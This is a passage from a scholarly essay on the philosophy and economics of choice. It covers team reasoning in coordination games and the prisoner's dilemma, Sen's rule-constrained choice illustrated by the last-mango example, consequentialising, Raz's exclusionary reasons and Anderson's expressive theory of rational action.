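Other philosophers have tried to start from goals instead. Donald Regan (1980) proposed that each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best consequences for everyone. Susan Hurley (1989) proposed asking first which goals ought to be pursued, no matter by whom, and then which possible group could best pursue them. Both proposals determine which group a person should act with, but only on the assumption that some goals are worth pursuing whoever one is. Gold (2014) notes in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that Hurley's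 and Anderson's principles both rely on a richer notion of rationality than finding the best means to an end.

Pauer-Studer makes two objections to Anderson. The first is that identification is unnecessary, because if it is right to act only on principles that everyone could adopt, people should do so whether or not they feel part of a community. The second is that Anderson ends up equating the rules of rationality with those of morality, as Pauer-Studer thinks the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard does. This makes it hard to explain how people can be committed to bad ends. Pauer-Studer prefers Sen's idea of rationality as reasoned scrutiny, in which morality is one of several standards a person can use.

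The second objection succeeds. Both prisoners can act on the principle "Neither of us talks", and it is best for the two of them. It passes Anderson's test among the people they identify with, although there may be nothing moral about it. To extend the test to their victims, Anderson would have to show that the prisoners ought to identify with the victims, and her pragmatic argument gives the prisoners little reason to.

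The first objection is right about moral duties, since a robber has a duty not to rob people however he sees himself, but it is less convincing about joint action. A footballer passes to another player because they are on the same side, and would be foolish to do so if that player had changed teams. The principle that people should do their part for their team may be valid for everyone, but they can apply it only if they know which team they are on.

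### Team reasoning

Team reasoning means asking which combination of actions is best for the group, then doing one's own part in it. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) present it as an argument with explicit premises. In their sense, identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective. Let S be the group, and let the function U measure how well each outcome serves its objective. A member then reasons as follows.

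1. I am a member of S.
2. Each member of S identifies with S.
3. Each member of S wants U to be as high as possible.
4. One combination of actions, A, gives a higher U than any other.
5. So I should do my part in A.

Premises 2 to 4 must be common knowledge, which means every member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. If S has only one member, the argument describes an individual choosing her own best action, so ordinary maximisation under certainty is a special case.

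The argument is most useful in a case that seems too easy to require it. Suppose Marta and another volunteer, Joe, hear the lifeboat alarm and cannot contact each other. The station keeps a fast boat and a slow boat at opposite ends of the harbour, and each needs a crew of two.

| | Joe goes to the fast boat | Joe goes to the slow boat |
|---|---|---|
| Marta goes to the fast boat | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
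| Marta goes to the slow boat | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Obviously they should both go to the fast boat, but standard game theory cannot explain why in this game, which is called Hi-Lo. If q is the probability that Joe goes to the fast boat, going there is worth 2q to Marta and going to the slow boat is worth 1 − q, so she should go to the fast boat if q is above 1/3. But Joe will go there only if he thinks it likely enough that she will, and he faces the same problem. Both going to the slow boat is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which neither could do better by changing only their own action. Knowing that the other is rational does not rule out this equilibrium. Team reasoners both go to the fast boat, because that is each person's part in the best combination.

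Caring about each other would not help Marta and Joe. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) point out in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* that the players in this game receive the same payoff in every outcome. If Marta gives a weight of 0.6 to her own payoff and 0.4 to Joe's, every number in the table stays the same. Marta also can't just assume that q is, say, 0.75. If that were a good reason for her to choose the fast boat, Joe could work this out and would certainly go there, so q would be 1. They could consistently both be certain that they will meet at the fast boat, but they could just as consistently both be certain that they will meet at the slow one.

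Team reasoning also recommends cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If U is the average of the two payoffs, it is 3 when both cooperate, 2 when only one does and 1 when both defect. The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that this is "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", because anyone who cooperates must care about something that the payoffs leave out. Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants when she thinks of herself as a separate agent, and that she has a different objective when she reasons as part of a team.

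Team reasoning does more than redescribe the payoffs so that cooperating maximises them. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −4 instead of 0. The average payoff is now 3 if both cooperate, 0 if one does and 1 if neither does. Two individuals who each want to maximise the average will cooperate only if they think the probability that the other will do so is above 1/4, so they may both defect because each expects the other to. Two team reasoners who know they are reasoning as a team will cooperate. Gold and Sugden make the same point with slightly different numbers. They think Sen's meta-rankings are still a form of individual reasoning, because a meta-ranking changes the ranking a person acts on but leaves her to choose by herself.

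Team reasoning keeps a single objective but changes who is maximising it. One might still ask why an individual should do her part. The economist Michael Bacharach, who developed one of the main versions of the theory, thought this was a matter of logic. If I believe that we should pass each other on the left, I must believe that I should pass you on the left. But if I know that you will pass on the right, I should pass on the right too. Gold replies to such doubts that standard decision theory has a similar gap, because it must explain why a person should do now what is best for her life as a whole. But showing that individual maximisers share the difficulty does not remove it. The inference from "we should" to "I should" is safe only if I can rely on the others to do their parts.

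### When others may not reason as a team

Bacharach's theory allows for this uncertainty. He thought that a prisoner's dilemma is like the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit. Players who notice that they would both gain from cooperating see the game as a problem for "us", while those who notice that one player could exploit the other see it as a problem for "me". Let w be the probability that each player, independently of the other, sees it as a problem for "us". Anyone who doesn't will defect. A team reasoner looks for the best plan for whichever players turn out to be team reasoners, knowing that there may be only one.

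Suppose the plan is for every team reasoner to cooperate. These are the possibilities with the standard payoffs and the average payoff as the group's objective.

| Who reasons as a team member | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | w² | 3 |
| Only one | 2w(1 − w) | 2 |
| Neither | (1 − w)² | 1 |

The expected value of the plan is therefore

3w² + 4w(1 − w) + (1 − w)² = 1 + 2w.

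The value is 1 if team reasoners defect and 1 + w if the plan tells only one of the two players to cooperate. Team reasoners should therefore cooperate whenever w is above zero, even if the other player will almost certainly exploit them. This is because a lone cooperator gets 0 but the other player gets 4, an average of 2, compared with 1 if both defect. An individual who wanted to maximise the average would also cooperate here, so this version of the game provides no special support for team reasoning.

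If a lone cooperator gets −4, the middle row becomes 0 and the value of the plan is 3w² + (1 − w)², or 1 − 2w + 4w². This is greater than 1 only if w is above 1/2. At w = 0.4 the plan is worth 0.84, and at w = 0.6 it is worth 1.24. Bacharach's team reasoner still maximises expected utility, but uses the group's utility and chooses among plans for the group.

Oddly, this calculation includes the chance that the team reasoner herself might not have seen the game as a problem for "us", although she knows that she has. If she counts only her uncertainty about the other player, having team reasoners cooperate is worth 3w and having them defect is worth 1, so she should cooperate if w is above 1/3. When w is between 1/3 and 1/2, the plan that looks best before anyone has considered the game differs from the one that looks best to a player already thinking as a team member. Bacharach's theory favours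 the earlier point of view, and a player who follows it needs a reason to keep to a plan made before she considered the game.

Robert Sugden, the economist who wrote *Theories of Team Agency* with Gold, has a more cautious version called mutually assured team reasoning. In it, a person does her part only if she has reason to believe that the other members also identify with the group, accept its objective and reason in the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this apparently circular condition to an international treaty, which each country can commit to in advance but which takes effect only once enough countries have ratified it. Public promises or experience can provide the assurance. For example, someone who has often seen people give directions to strangers has reason to expect that they will keep doing so. She must still decide whether she wants to reason this way herself.

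Sugden requires the group's objective to benefit every member, so it cannot be the sum or average of their payoffs, which can rise while one member loses. Bacharach allowed that people might sacrifice themselves for a group, as some nationalists do. The two theories also differ about risk. If w is 0.9 and a lone cooperator gets −4, cooperating is worth 2.44 to the group by Bacharach's calculation, so his team reasoner cooperates. Sugden's team reasoner cooperates only if a probability of 0.9 gives her enough assurance. Gold points out that Sugden's reasoner does not maximise expected utility under uncertainty.

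Sugden's version therefore departs further from the standard theory and comes closer to what Sen had in mind. A member acknowledges the group's objective and is ready to do her part, but she need not want to advance it if the others don't. Pettit could still say that once she acts, the group's goal is one of her own. The weakness of Sugden's version is that it doesn't specify how much assurance a member needs. If she demands certainty, she will miss many opportunities to cooperate, but if she accepts less, she needs some way to decide when the risk is worth taking.

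### Kantian alternatives

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) describe a different kind of cooperator in *Homo Moralis*. She is an individual who cares partly about her own payoff and partly about what her payoff would be if everyone acted as she does. If x is her action, y is the other player's and π is her payoff, she maximises

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where κ, her moral weight, is between 0 and 1. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if q is the probability that the other player cooperates, her two options score as follows.

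- Cooperate: (1 − κ) × 3q + 3κ
- Defect: (1 − κ) × (3q + 1) + κ

Cooperating is better by 3κ − 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. Her belief about the other player makes no difference here, but it would if a lone cooperator got −4. She would then need a moral weight above 1/3 if she were certain that he would cooperate, and above 5/7 if she were certain that he would defect.

*Homo moralis* does not need to identify with anyone, and her morality is just one component of the quantity she maximises. But she differs from an altruist, as the two boats show. Suppose Marta is certain that Joe is going to the slow boat. Going to the fast boat scores 2κ and going to the slow boat scores 1, so she goes to the fast boat if her moral weight, κ, is above 1/2. Two people with moral weights this high will always meet at the fast boat, which concern for each other's payoffs alone could not guarantee.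 However, if Joe really has gone to the slow boat, Marta will be at a boat she can't launch alone. A team reasoner who knew that Joe was not reasoning as part of the team would take his choice into account and go to the slow boat.

Alger and Weibull argue that evolution could favour people who prefer to do what would work well if everyone did it. This preference can spread if those who inherit it tend to interact with others who share it. The evolutionarily stable weight on this moral preference depends on how strong that tendency is.

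The economist John Roemer changes how people choose without changing their payoffs. In his Kantian equilibrium, nobody would prefer that everyone change their action in the same way. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma asks which action she would like both of them to take. She cooperates because she gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. She is maximising her own payoff, but she doesn't consider changing her action while the other player's stays the same.

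Roemer's rule and team reasoning give different recommendations when a group does best if its members act differently. Suppose the payoff from defecting against a cooperator is 8 instead of 4. The average payoff is then 4 if exactly one player cooperates, but only 3 if both do. The best plan for a team is therefore for one member to cooperate and the other to defect. There are two equally good ways to do this, so premise 4 fails and the team needs some way to decide who does which. If Kantian players must use the same strategy but can randomise, each does best by cooperating with probability 3/4. Their average payoff is then 3.25, which is less than 4 because using the same strategy prevents them from reliably taking different roles.

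### Testing the theories

When people play the prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money, 40 to 50 per cent typically cooperate, according to Gold and Sugden. Bacharach thought his theory explained this mixture, but one can choose w to match almost any proportion. Altruism, reciprocity and moral weight can explain it too. In experiments that Anderson reviews in *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000), players acting as firms offered generous wages to players acting as workers, who responded with more effort than they had to make, at a cost to themselves. This is evidence against pure self-interest, but the workers may simply have been repaying kindness.

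Nearly everyone chooses the better option in Hi-Lo experiments, as team reasoning predicts, but much simpler reasoning leads to the same choice. If Marta has no idea what Joe will do and treats his options as equally likely, the fast boat is worth 1 to her and the slow boat 0.5.

Colman and colleagues designed games in which team reasoning and standard game theory recommend different choices. Each game had a single Nash equilibrium and another outcome that was better for both players. In the first experiment, 81 participants, mostly undergraduates, chose among five options in realistic stories. Some stories were meant to encourage thinking as a group and others as an individual. Participants earned £4 to £13, depending on their result in one randomly chosen game. The second experiment used abstract games with three options and no story. In both experiments, most players preferred the team-reasoning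 option to the equilibrium one. This is good evidence against the prediction that players will choose the equilibrium, but weaker evidence for team reasoning, because the outcomes that were best for the team also had the highest total payoffs. A player reasoning as an individual could have made the same choices if they cared about the total and expected the other player to as well.

Pure coordination games avoid this problem because the players' interests coincide. Suppose two strangers will each win a prize if they separately name the same restaurant out of three popular pizzerias and one dull café. Cognitive hierarchy theory, the main rival to team reasoning as an explanation, holds that people guess which option others would be drawn to without thinking, and respond to that guess. Few people are drawn to the café, so on this theory the players would name a pizzeria. Team reasoners would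 look for a rule that leads them both to the same answer, such as naming the odd one out, which is the café. If they each picked a pizzeria at random instead, they would have only a one in three chance of matching.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in two experiments on coordination games that people played only once. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. From these results and questionnaires, they concluded that how people reason depends on the context. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, then tested team reasoning against the simpler idea that players respond to the other person's choice as if it were random. They devised new games for which the two accounts make different predictions, and the results did not fit the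 simpler idea.

These experiments suggest that people sometimes reason as a team, but they don't show how to predict when. In experiments by Andrew Schotter, which Anderson also reviews, people were more willing to make costly efforts for a group if it had cooperated before, if its members could easily coordinate, and if they would not lose heavily if the others held back. A history of cooperation could provide the assurance that Sugden requires, and the effect of possible losses fits Bacharach's calculation, in which a payoff of −4 for a lone cooperator raises the required w from just above zero to 1/2. But both findings are also consistent with individuals estimating what the others will do and maximising accordingly.

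## Choosing within self-imposed rules

A driver who lets other people out of side roads limits how far she pursues her own goals, but she and the other drivers have no shared objective, so team reasoning doesn't describe her. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) models people like her as first ruling out the options that their own rules forbid, then choosing among the rest by their ordinary preferences. With this model, we can prove when their choices fit a single ranking and when they don't.

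### The last mango

In an example adapted from Sen, a dinner guest named Nora prefers mangoes to apples but will not take the last mango.

| Menu | In the basket | Nora takes |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 mango, 2 apples | An apple |
| T | 2 mangoes, 2 apples | A mango |

Her choices violate a standard test of consistency, the contraction condition, which Sen had called Property alpha. If someone would choose an option from a menu, the condition requires that she still choose it when other options are removed. In the same way, the fastest runner in Europe must be the fastest in her own country. Nora would choose either mango from T, and one of those mangoes is also in S, but she does not choose it from S.

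She also violates Paul Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that someone who takes x and rejects y when both are available should never take y and reject x when both are available. Nora takes a mango and rejects the apples in one case, and does the opposite in the other. Someone who always takes the top option in one fixed ranking cannot violate either condition, because removing other options never moves an option down the ranking.

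In his presidential address to the Econometric Society, published in 1993, Sen argued that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses a second example from the address, and this example has a different explanation. A woman accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine.

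Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to her, staying at home 5, tea in a house where people take cocaine 2, and cocaine 0. If the host mentions only tea, she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that people take cocaine there, so going is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. Once he offers cocaine, tea is worth only 2, so she stays at home. She violates alpha, because she chooses home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, yet she maximises expected utility throughout, because she learned about her host from the larger menu. Nora, by contrast, learns nothing about the fruit from the second mango, but its presence changes whether taking a mango deprives other people of the chance to have one.

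### Outcomes that include the choice

One way to make sense of Nora's choices is to describe their outcomes more fully. Sen called the end result of a choice, such as having a mango, a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how that result came about, especially who chose it and from what menu. Nora might value four comprehensive outcomes as follows.

| Comprehensive outcome | Value to Nora |
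|---|---|
| She takes a mango and leaves another | 10 |
| The host hands her the last mango | 9 |
| She takes an apple and leaves the last mango | 6 |
| She takes the last mango | 2 |

The second and fourth outcomes have the same culmination but very different values. Sen called this chooser dependence. He imagined a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair but will not rush to it himself. Sen's Dr. Chang, who has one dose of medicine for two sick children, would likewise rather draw lots than choose between them.

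With these values, Nora is a maximiser. She gets 6 rather than 2 when there is one mango, and 10 rather than a lower value when there are two. Sen welcomed this result. He held that maximising behaviour, suitably formulated, can accommodate people who care about how a choice is made, although their choices will lack regularities that standard models assume. He therefore objected to ranking options only by their end results, and to the consistency tests that rely on such rankings.

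The comprehensive outcome may also include what the other guests think of Nora. If that were her only reason for leaving the last mango, she would take it when nobody was looking. If she leaves it even then, she is not being polite only to protect her reputation.

### Striking out options

Sen's other way of representing Nora uses a permissibility function, K, instead of putting a value on taking the last mango. K maps each menu to the options she allows herself to consider. She then proceeds as follows.

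1. She starts with the menu, S.
2. She strikes out whatever her rules forbid, which leaves K(S).
3. She compares the remaining options by her ordinary ranking, R, and takes a maximal one, meaning one to which she strictly prefers no other (it need not be at least as good as all the others).

In symbols, C(S) = M(K(S), R), where C(S) is the set of options she might choose and M(K(S), R) is the set of options in K(S) that are maximal under R. Nora's R ranks mangoes above apples in both cases. When the basket holds one mango, K(S) contains only the two apples, so she takes an apple. When it holds two mangoes, K removes nothing, so she takes a mango.

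An economist can always describe her as choosing from the whole menu by some other ranking, provided that the ranking can differ from menu to menu (Sen's Theorem 6.1). This ranking keeps R's order between permitted options and places every permitted option above every forbidden one. As long as K(S) is not empty, the maximal options in S are then exactly the options that are maximal under R in K(S).

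Theorem 6.2 establishes that a single ranking for all menus sometimes cannot reproduce a person's choices, and Nora's choices are enough to prove it. Suppose a single ranking did reproduce them. She might take either mango from T, so nothing in T would rank strictly above either of them. Everything in S is also in T, so nothing in S would rank strictly above the mango there. That mango would therefore be maximal in S, but Nora won't take it.

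A single ranking can reproduce the choices that some rules produce. Suppose a vegetarian's rule excludes meat from every menu. A ranking with all the meat dishes at the bottom leads to the same choices whenever the menu includes anything else, so we cannot tell from his orders whether he has a rule or just hates meat. If only meat is available, the ranking implies that he will eat the dish he dislikes least, while the rule implies that he will go hungry. But even this difference disappears if "eat nothing" counts as an option and ranks above meat. Theorem 6.2 applies to rules, such as Nora's, that forbid an option on one menu and allow it on another.

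The as-if ranking reproduces Nora's choices from each basket, but it would mislead a host who wanted to please her. For the basket with one mango, it ranks apples highest, so he would expect her to be disappointed if he gave her the mango, when she would be delighted. The two-step account avoids this mistake because it separates what she likes from what she thinks she may take. Sen accepted that as-if rankings work formally, but he thought understanding this kind of behaviour takes more than proving two descriptions equivalent.

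### Redescribing the options

Philosophers have made a similar attempt to turn rules into rankings. To "consequentialise" a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that the acts the theory permits are exactly those with the best outcomes. In *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, Douglas Portmore (2007) proposes doing this by taking whatever the theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how good the outcome is. He argues that this works for any plausible theory. Consequentialising appeals to people who find it hard to believe that bringing about the best outcome could be wrong, but who also think there are some things one must not do.

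Suppose Clara keeps her promises even when breaking one would do more good, so she refuses to break a promise to stop five strangers from breaking equally serious ones. If a ranking of outcomes counts broken promises equally, whoever breaks them, then one broken promise is better than five. To match her refusal, the ranking must count a promise broken by Clara as worse than five broken by others. The strangers could not all use this ranking, because each would need one that gives special weight to his own promises. If Clara also refuses to break a promise today to prevent herself from breaking two next month, the ranking must depend on the date as well.

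James Dreier (1993), in *Structures of Normative Theories*, accepts rankings that differ from person to person. He concludes that whether a theory is consequentialist matters less than whether it gives everyone the same aims. Campbell Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, objects that allowing such rankings risks leaving consequentialism with no content. He proposes stricter conditions, including that the ranking be the same for everyone and that there always be at least one right act. Clara's theory fails the first condition. The second excludes any theory on which someone who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whatever she does.

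Consequentialising therefore reproduces a theory's verdicts but may not explain them. If the only reason to rank Clara's breaking her promise below five breaches by others is that she ought not to break it, the ranking cannot explain why she ought not to. To explain her duty, a consequentialist would need an independent reason for Clara to prefer the outcome in which she keeps her word.

An economist could take redescription further and treat "a mango from this basket" and "a mango from that basket" as different options. Nora would no longer violate alpha, because no option would appear on two menus. But neither would a guest who, for no reason, took a mango when there were pears in the basket and an apple when there were plums. Sen objects that unlimited redescription preserves the consistency conditions only by making them compatible with any choice.

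Sen's own procedure has the same weakness if we can choose K freely. If K removes from each menu everything that the person did not choose, and R ranks all options equally, the procedure reproduces any behaviour, including that of the guest with the pears and plums. It is informative only if we know the person's rules from some other source or limit the kinds of rules she might have.

### Rules precise enough to test

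Bossert and Suzumura start with the norm, which they represent as a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option the norm forbids choosing from it. Nora's list includes the basket with one mango paired with that mango, but not the basket with two mangoes paired with the same mango. The norm can forbid anything as long as it leaves at least one option on every menu. They call a person's choices rational relative to the norm if there is some ranking on which the person always takes the permitted options that are at least as good as every other permitted option. This is slightly stricter than Sen's rule, which requires only that no permitted option be better.

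They then adapt the idea of revealed preference. Ordinarily, choosing x when y is available reveals that x is at least as good as y. On their account, it reveals this only if the norm permitted y. So Nora reveals nothing about how she compares apples with mangoes when she takes an apple and leaves the last mango, but when she takes a mango from the basket with two, she reveals that she likes mangoes at least as much as apples.

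Their first theorem gives the condition her choices must meet for some ranking to fit them. Her choices from a menu must include every permitted option that she has revealed to be at least as good as all the other permitted options. Suppose Nora takes a mango from a basket with two mangoes, two apples and a pear, but always takes an apple when the pear is missing. She fails the test, because her norm forbids nothing in either basket and so cannot explain the switch. A second theorem covers rankings that can have gaps but have no cycles that include a strict preference. A third covers complete and transitive rankings, for which the test also counts indirect evidence, such as her revealing x to be at least as good as y in one choice and y at least as good as z in another.

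Bossert and Suzumura have therefore shown that someone can follow rules and still have orderly preferences, but not how to discover the rules from her choices. Baigent (2007), in *Choice, Norms and Revealed Preference*, examined procedures that combine norms with other criteria in a fixed order of priority. He found that the resulting choices may or may not be consistent with optimising a preference, and concluded that studying particular classes of norms is more fruitful than studying norms in general.

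*Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (1996), by Baigent and Gaertner, is an early example of this approach. It characterises someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake if one slice is larger than all the others, but takes one of the largest if several are tied. This rule makes sense for cake, because nearly everyone would like a bigger slice. Bossert and Suzumura point out that it makes less sense for a basket with an apple and an orange. If a guest prefers apples, manners do not require her to take the orange, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges. Nora's rule also depends on what other people want. If she knew that the other guests disliked mangoes, leaving the last one would benefit nobody.

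Xu (2007), in *Norm-Constrained Choices*, puts several such rules into one framework. As in Sen's model, the person rejects some options, then takes the best of what remains. A modest person rejects the top option. Someone who follows a norm of moderation, which Xu connects with Confucius, chooses the middle option, or the one just below the middle if there is an even number. If all the slices are different sizes and both people like cake, they choose as follows.

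| Slices on offer | The modest person takes | The moderate person takes |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | The only slice |
| Two | The smaller | The smaller |
| Three | The middle one | The middle one |
| Four | The second largest | The third largest |

Offering two or three slices would not distinguish the two people's rules, but offering one or four would. Xu also proves which patterns of choice each rule requires. For example, both people take the smallest of three slices when it is offered with only one of the others, but neither takes it when all three are on offer. Someone who did would be following a different rule. Conditions like this prevent a theorist from inventing a new norm after each choice to explain it.

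Xu's third norm is a form of protest, based on an example of Sen's. A woman reads the government's newspaper when she has several to choose from, but refuses to read it once the government bans the others. Xu gives two versions of the norm. In the stronger version, she rejects any newspaper that she would refuse as the only option, so she would never read the government's paper, although she does in Sen's example. In the weaker version, she rejects all the available papers only if she would refuse each of them as the only option. She can then read the government's paper as long as another available paper is one she would accept as the only option.

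Even the weaker version leaves out why the options are limited. The woman objects to the ban, but Xu's norm depends only on which options are on the menu. If a village shop had sold out of every other newspaper, the menu would be the same, and she would presumably buy the government's paper without hesitation. To represent her protest properly, we need to include the reason there is only one newspaper, either in the description of the outcome or in what determines K.

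Other models apply criteria in sequence instead of using a list of forbidden choices. Manzini and Mariotti's *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* builds on an idea of the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which the first criterion that separates two options by more than a fixed threshold determines the choice. For example, someone might compare two jobs by salary if the difference is more than £1,000, and otherwise by the length of the commute.

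| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 20 minutes |
| B | £30,800 | 40 minutes |
| C | £31,600 | 60 minutes |

She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the salaries are close and the first job has the shorter commute. But she prefers C to A, because C pays £1,600 more. If she applies the criteria in turn to all three, she eliminates A because C pays more, and then C because B has a shorter commute. So she chooses B when all three are available, but A when only A and B are. This violates alpha, even though she isn't following any rule of manners or morality.

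However, this method cannot reproduce the choices of Xu's modest guest. Offered slices in pairs, the guest takes the small slice over the medium one and the small slice over the large one. So for each of the other slices, the first criterion that separates it from the small slice must favour the small one. When all three slices are offered, neither of the others can eliminate the small slice, and the first criterion that separates the small and medium slices eliminates the medium one. But the guest takes the medium slice. Her rule depends on how a slice compares with all the others on offer, which a series of pairwise comparisons cannot capture.

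Dietrich and List object that the classical theory does not distinguish polite guests from people who are simply irrational, since both violate the weak axiom. They explain choices by the properties that motivate the person. Some of these properties, such as being a mango, belong to an option whatever else is available. Others, such as being the last mango, depend on the context. The person ranks combinations of properties and uses the same ranking for every menu. Nora ranks "a mango, but not the last" above "an apple", and "an apple" above "the last mango".

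This again redescribes the options, but within limits. A mango is the last one whether the basket also contains pears, plums or only apples, so if Nora leaves the last mango in one case, the theory predicts that she will leave it in the others. The guest who reacts to pears and plums for no reason could count as a maximiser only if we treated the presence of pears as something that motivates him, and we would need evidence for that. A maximising account limited in this way may predict what Nora takes from a basket as well as Sen's does, so a case for the two-step account has to rest on how she deliberates, or on what she would do if the stakes were different.

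### Removing reasons instead of options

Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) describes another way rules restrict deliberation. An ordinary reason counts for or against an act, while an exclusionary reason is a reason not to act for certain other reasons. Raz thought that a promise or an order typically gives someone both an ordinary reason to do what she promised or was ordered to do and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the considerations against it.

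In one of Joseph Raz's examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education only in the son's interests. If Colin sends the boy to a private school, he can't afford to leave his job and write a book, but his promise excludes this as a reason against the school.

| | Value for the son | Value for Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Private school | 8 | 1 |
| State school | 7 | 5 |

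If Colin counted everything, he would choose the state school, by 12 to 9. Because of his promise, he ignores the second column and chooses the private school. His promise does not rule out the state school, however. If it had scored 9 for the son instead of 7, Colin would have chosen it, and it would not matter that it also suited him. A permissibility function that excluded the state school would give the right answer for the actual scores but the wrong one for the changed ones.

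Nora's rule could work either way. If K removes the last mango, nothing can count in favour of taking it. But suppose she is looking after a child who is allergic to apples and has had nothing to eat. If her rule only excludes her own liking for mangoes, the child's hunger still counts and she can take the mango for him. To get the same result with K, she would have to build in an exception, and she might need many. Exclusionary reasons are more flexible, but they are harder to observe because they restrict a person's reasons for acting rather than her actions.

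The legal philosopher Stephen Perry suggested that exclusion is an extreme case of giving a reason less weight than one otherwise would. On this view, exclusion looks more like maximisation, because Colin multiplies his own interests by zero, adds up the rest and chooses the school with the higher score. Considered alone, his decision about schools is exactly that of a maximiser who cares only about his son. It is unusual because he counts his own interests again when he plans a family holiday. His promise determines which objective he uses for each decision, and he could not have derived that rule from either objective.

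### Removing or weighing

Uncertainty can help to distinguish a rule from a preference, as with the distress call that might be a hoax. Suppose Nora values a mango at 10 and an apple at 6, and counts the bad manners of taking the last mango as a loss of 8. There is only one mango in the basket, but there is a probability p that the host has more in the kitchen. If she weighs the possible loss against the value of the fruit, taking the mango is worth 10 − 8 × (1 − p), or 2 + 8p, so she takes it if p is above 0.5. If the apples are bruised and worth only 3, she takes it if p is above 0.125.

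If she has a rule instead, she must decide how it applies when she does not know whether the mango is the last. She could refuse any mango that might be the last, and so leave it even if p is 0.99. She could refuse only when she is sure it is the last, and so take it even if p is 0.01. Or she could set a threshold in between. Whichever she picks, bruises on the apples make no difference to what the rule allows. Sen's procedure does not determine which she should pick, because K takes a menu as given and includes no instructions for handling probabilities.

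Programmers face the same choice when they design software agents, programs that select and carry out plans without step-by-step instructions. *Norm-Based Behaviour Modification in BDI Agents* (Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck, 2009) describes agents that respond to a new prohibition by suppressing the plans that would violate it, much as K does. The agents in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Zohreh Shams and colleagues, 2017) instead score each plan by the value of the goals it achieves, minus penalties for the norms it violates. This second type of agent maximises a single quantity, so it will break any norm if the goals are valuable enough. An agent that filters its plans won't do this, but its norms may rule out every plan it has, and then the programmer must decide which norm the agent may break.

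## Anderson's theory of action as the expression of attitudes

Colin's promise stops him from counting his own interests when he chooses a school for his son. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that attitudes such as love and respect also determine which reasons people may act on, even if they have made no promise. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she develops this idea into a general theory of rational action, in which an act is rational if it adequately expresses the attitudes that people and things merit.

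### Many ways of valuing

Anderson holds that to judge something good is to judge that it makes sense to value it. Someone can value a thing without judging it good, as when she laughs at a racist joke and is then embarrassed because it did not merit laughter. She can also judge a thing good without valuing it, as when she sees that a joke is funny but is too depressed to laugh.

Anderson's theory is one of the fitting attitude theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*. These theories explain value in terms of the attitudes that are fitting, whereas robust realists think that things have value independently of human responses, just as they have shapes and sizes. Franz Brentano, an early proponent of the fitting attitude view, held that a thing is good if and only if it is correct to love it. Anderson adds that there are many ways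 of valuing; for example, romantic love differs from parental love, and respect and admiration are not kinds of love.

This makes her a pluralist. Anderson thinks different attitudes have different standards. We admire athletes only if they have skill and dedication, but parents can love a baby whatever she is like. Someone may cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her, and it would make sense to stop cherishing it if the friend became an enemy. So Anderson thinks that people who believed, as a monist might, that everything good merits a single attitude such as desire could no longer make sense of their own responses.

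In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes define an attitude towards a person as a set of dispositions to notice things about that person, feel emotions, deliberate and act. When a toddler pokes a key into an electrical socket, a loving parent notices and feels alarm, which makes the danger stand out as an urgent reason to act. The attitude also includes norms about what to count as a reason, so a father who never treats his daughter's interests as reasons to help her does not love her, whatever he feels when he thinks of her.

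Anderson starts with people and things rather than with a ranking of outcomes, or states of affairs, as a maximiser does. In a passage quoted in Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996), Anderson holds that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities or things they involve. For example, a child's recovery from an illness matters because the child matters.

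Nobody can care about everything that is worth caring about. What is important to a person depends partly on her relationships and partly on her ideals, her conceptions of the kind of person she ought to be. Anderson contrasts a desire to stand up for one's beliefs with a desire to linger on the telephone. Someone with an ideal of integrity would despise herself if she lost the first desire, but could give up long phone calls without thinking less of herself. Two people with different ideals can therefore reasonably give their time to different things.

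### Reasons that express an attitude

Anderson and Pildes hold that to express an attitude is to act on the reasons it gives, so each norm for expressing an attitude has the form "Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A."

An example adapted from Christine Korsgaard illustrates the theory. If I stay away from my mother in hospital so that she won't catch my illness, I do nothing wrong. If I stay away to spare myself unpleasantness, I am being callous. So staying away is not always wrong, and neither is sparing myself unpleasantness, which is a perfectly good reason for not watching television. The fault lies in treating the wish to spare myself unpleasantness as a reason not to visit her.

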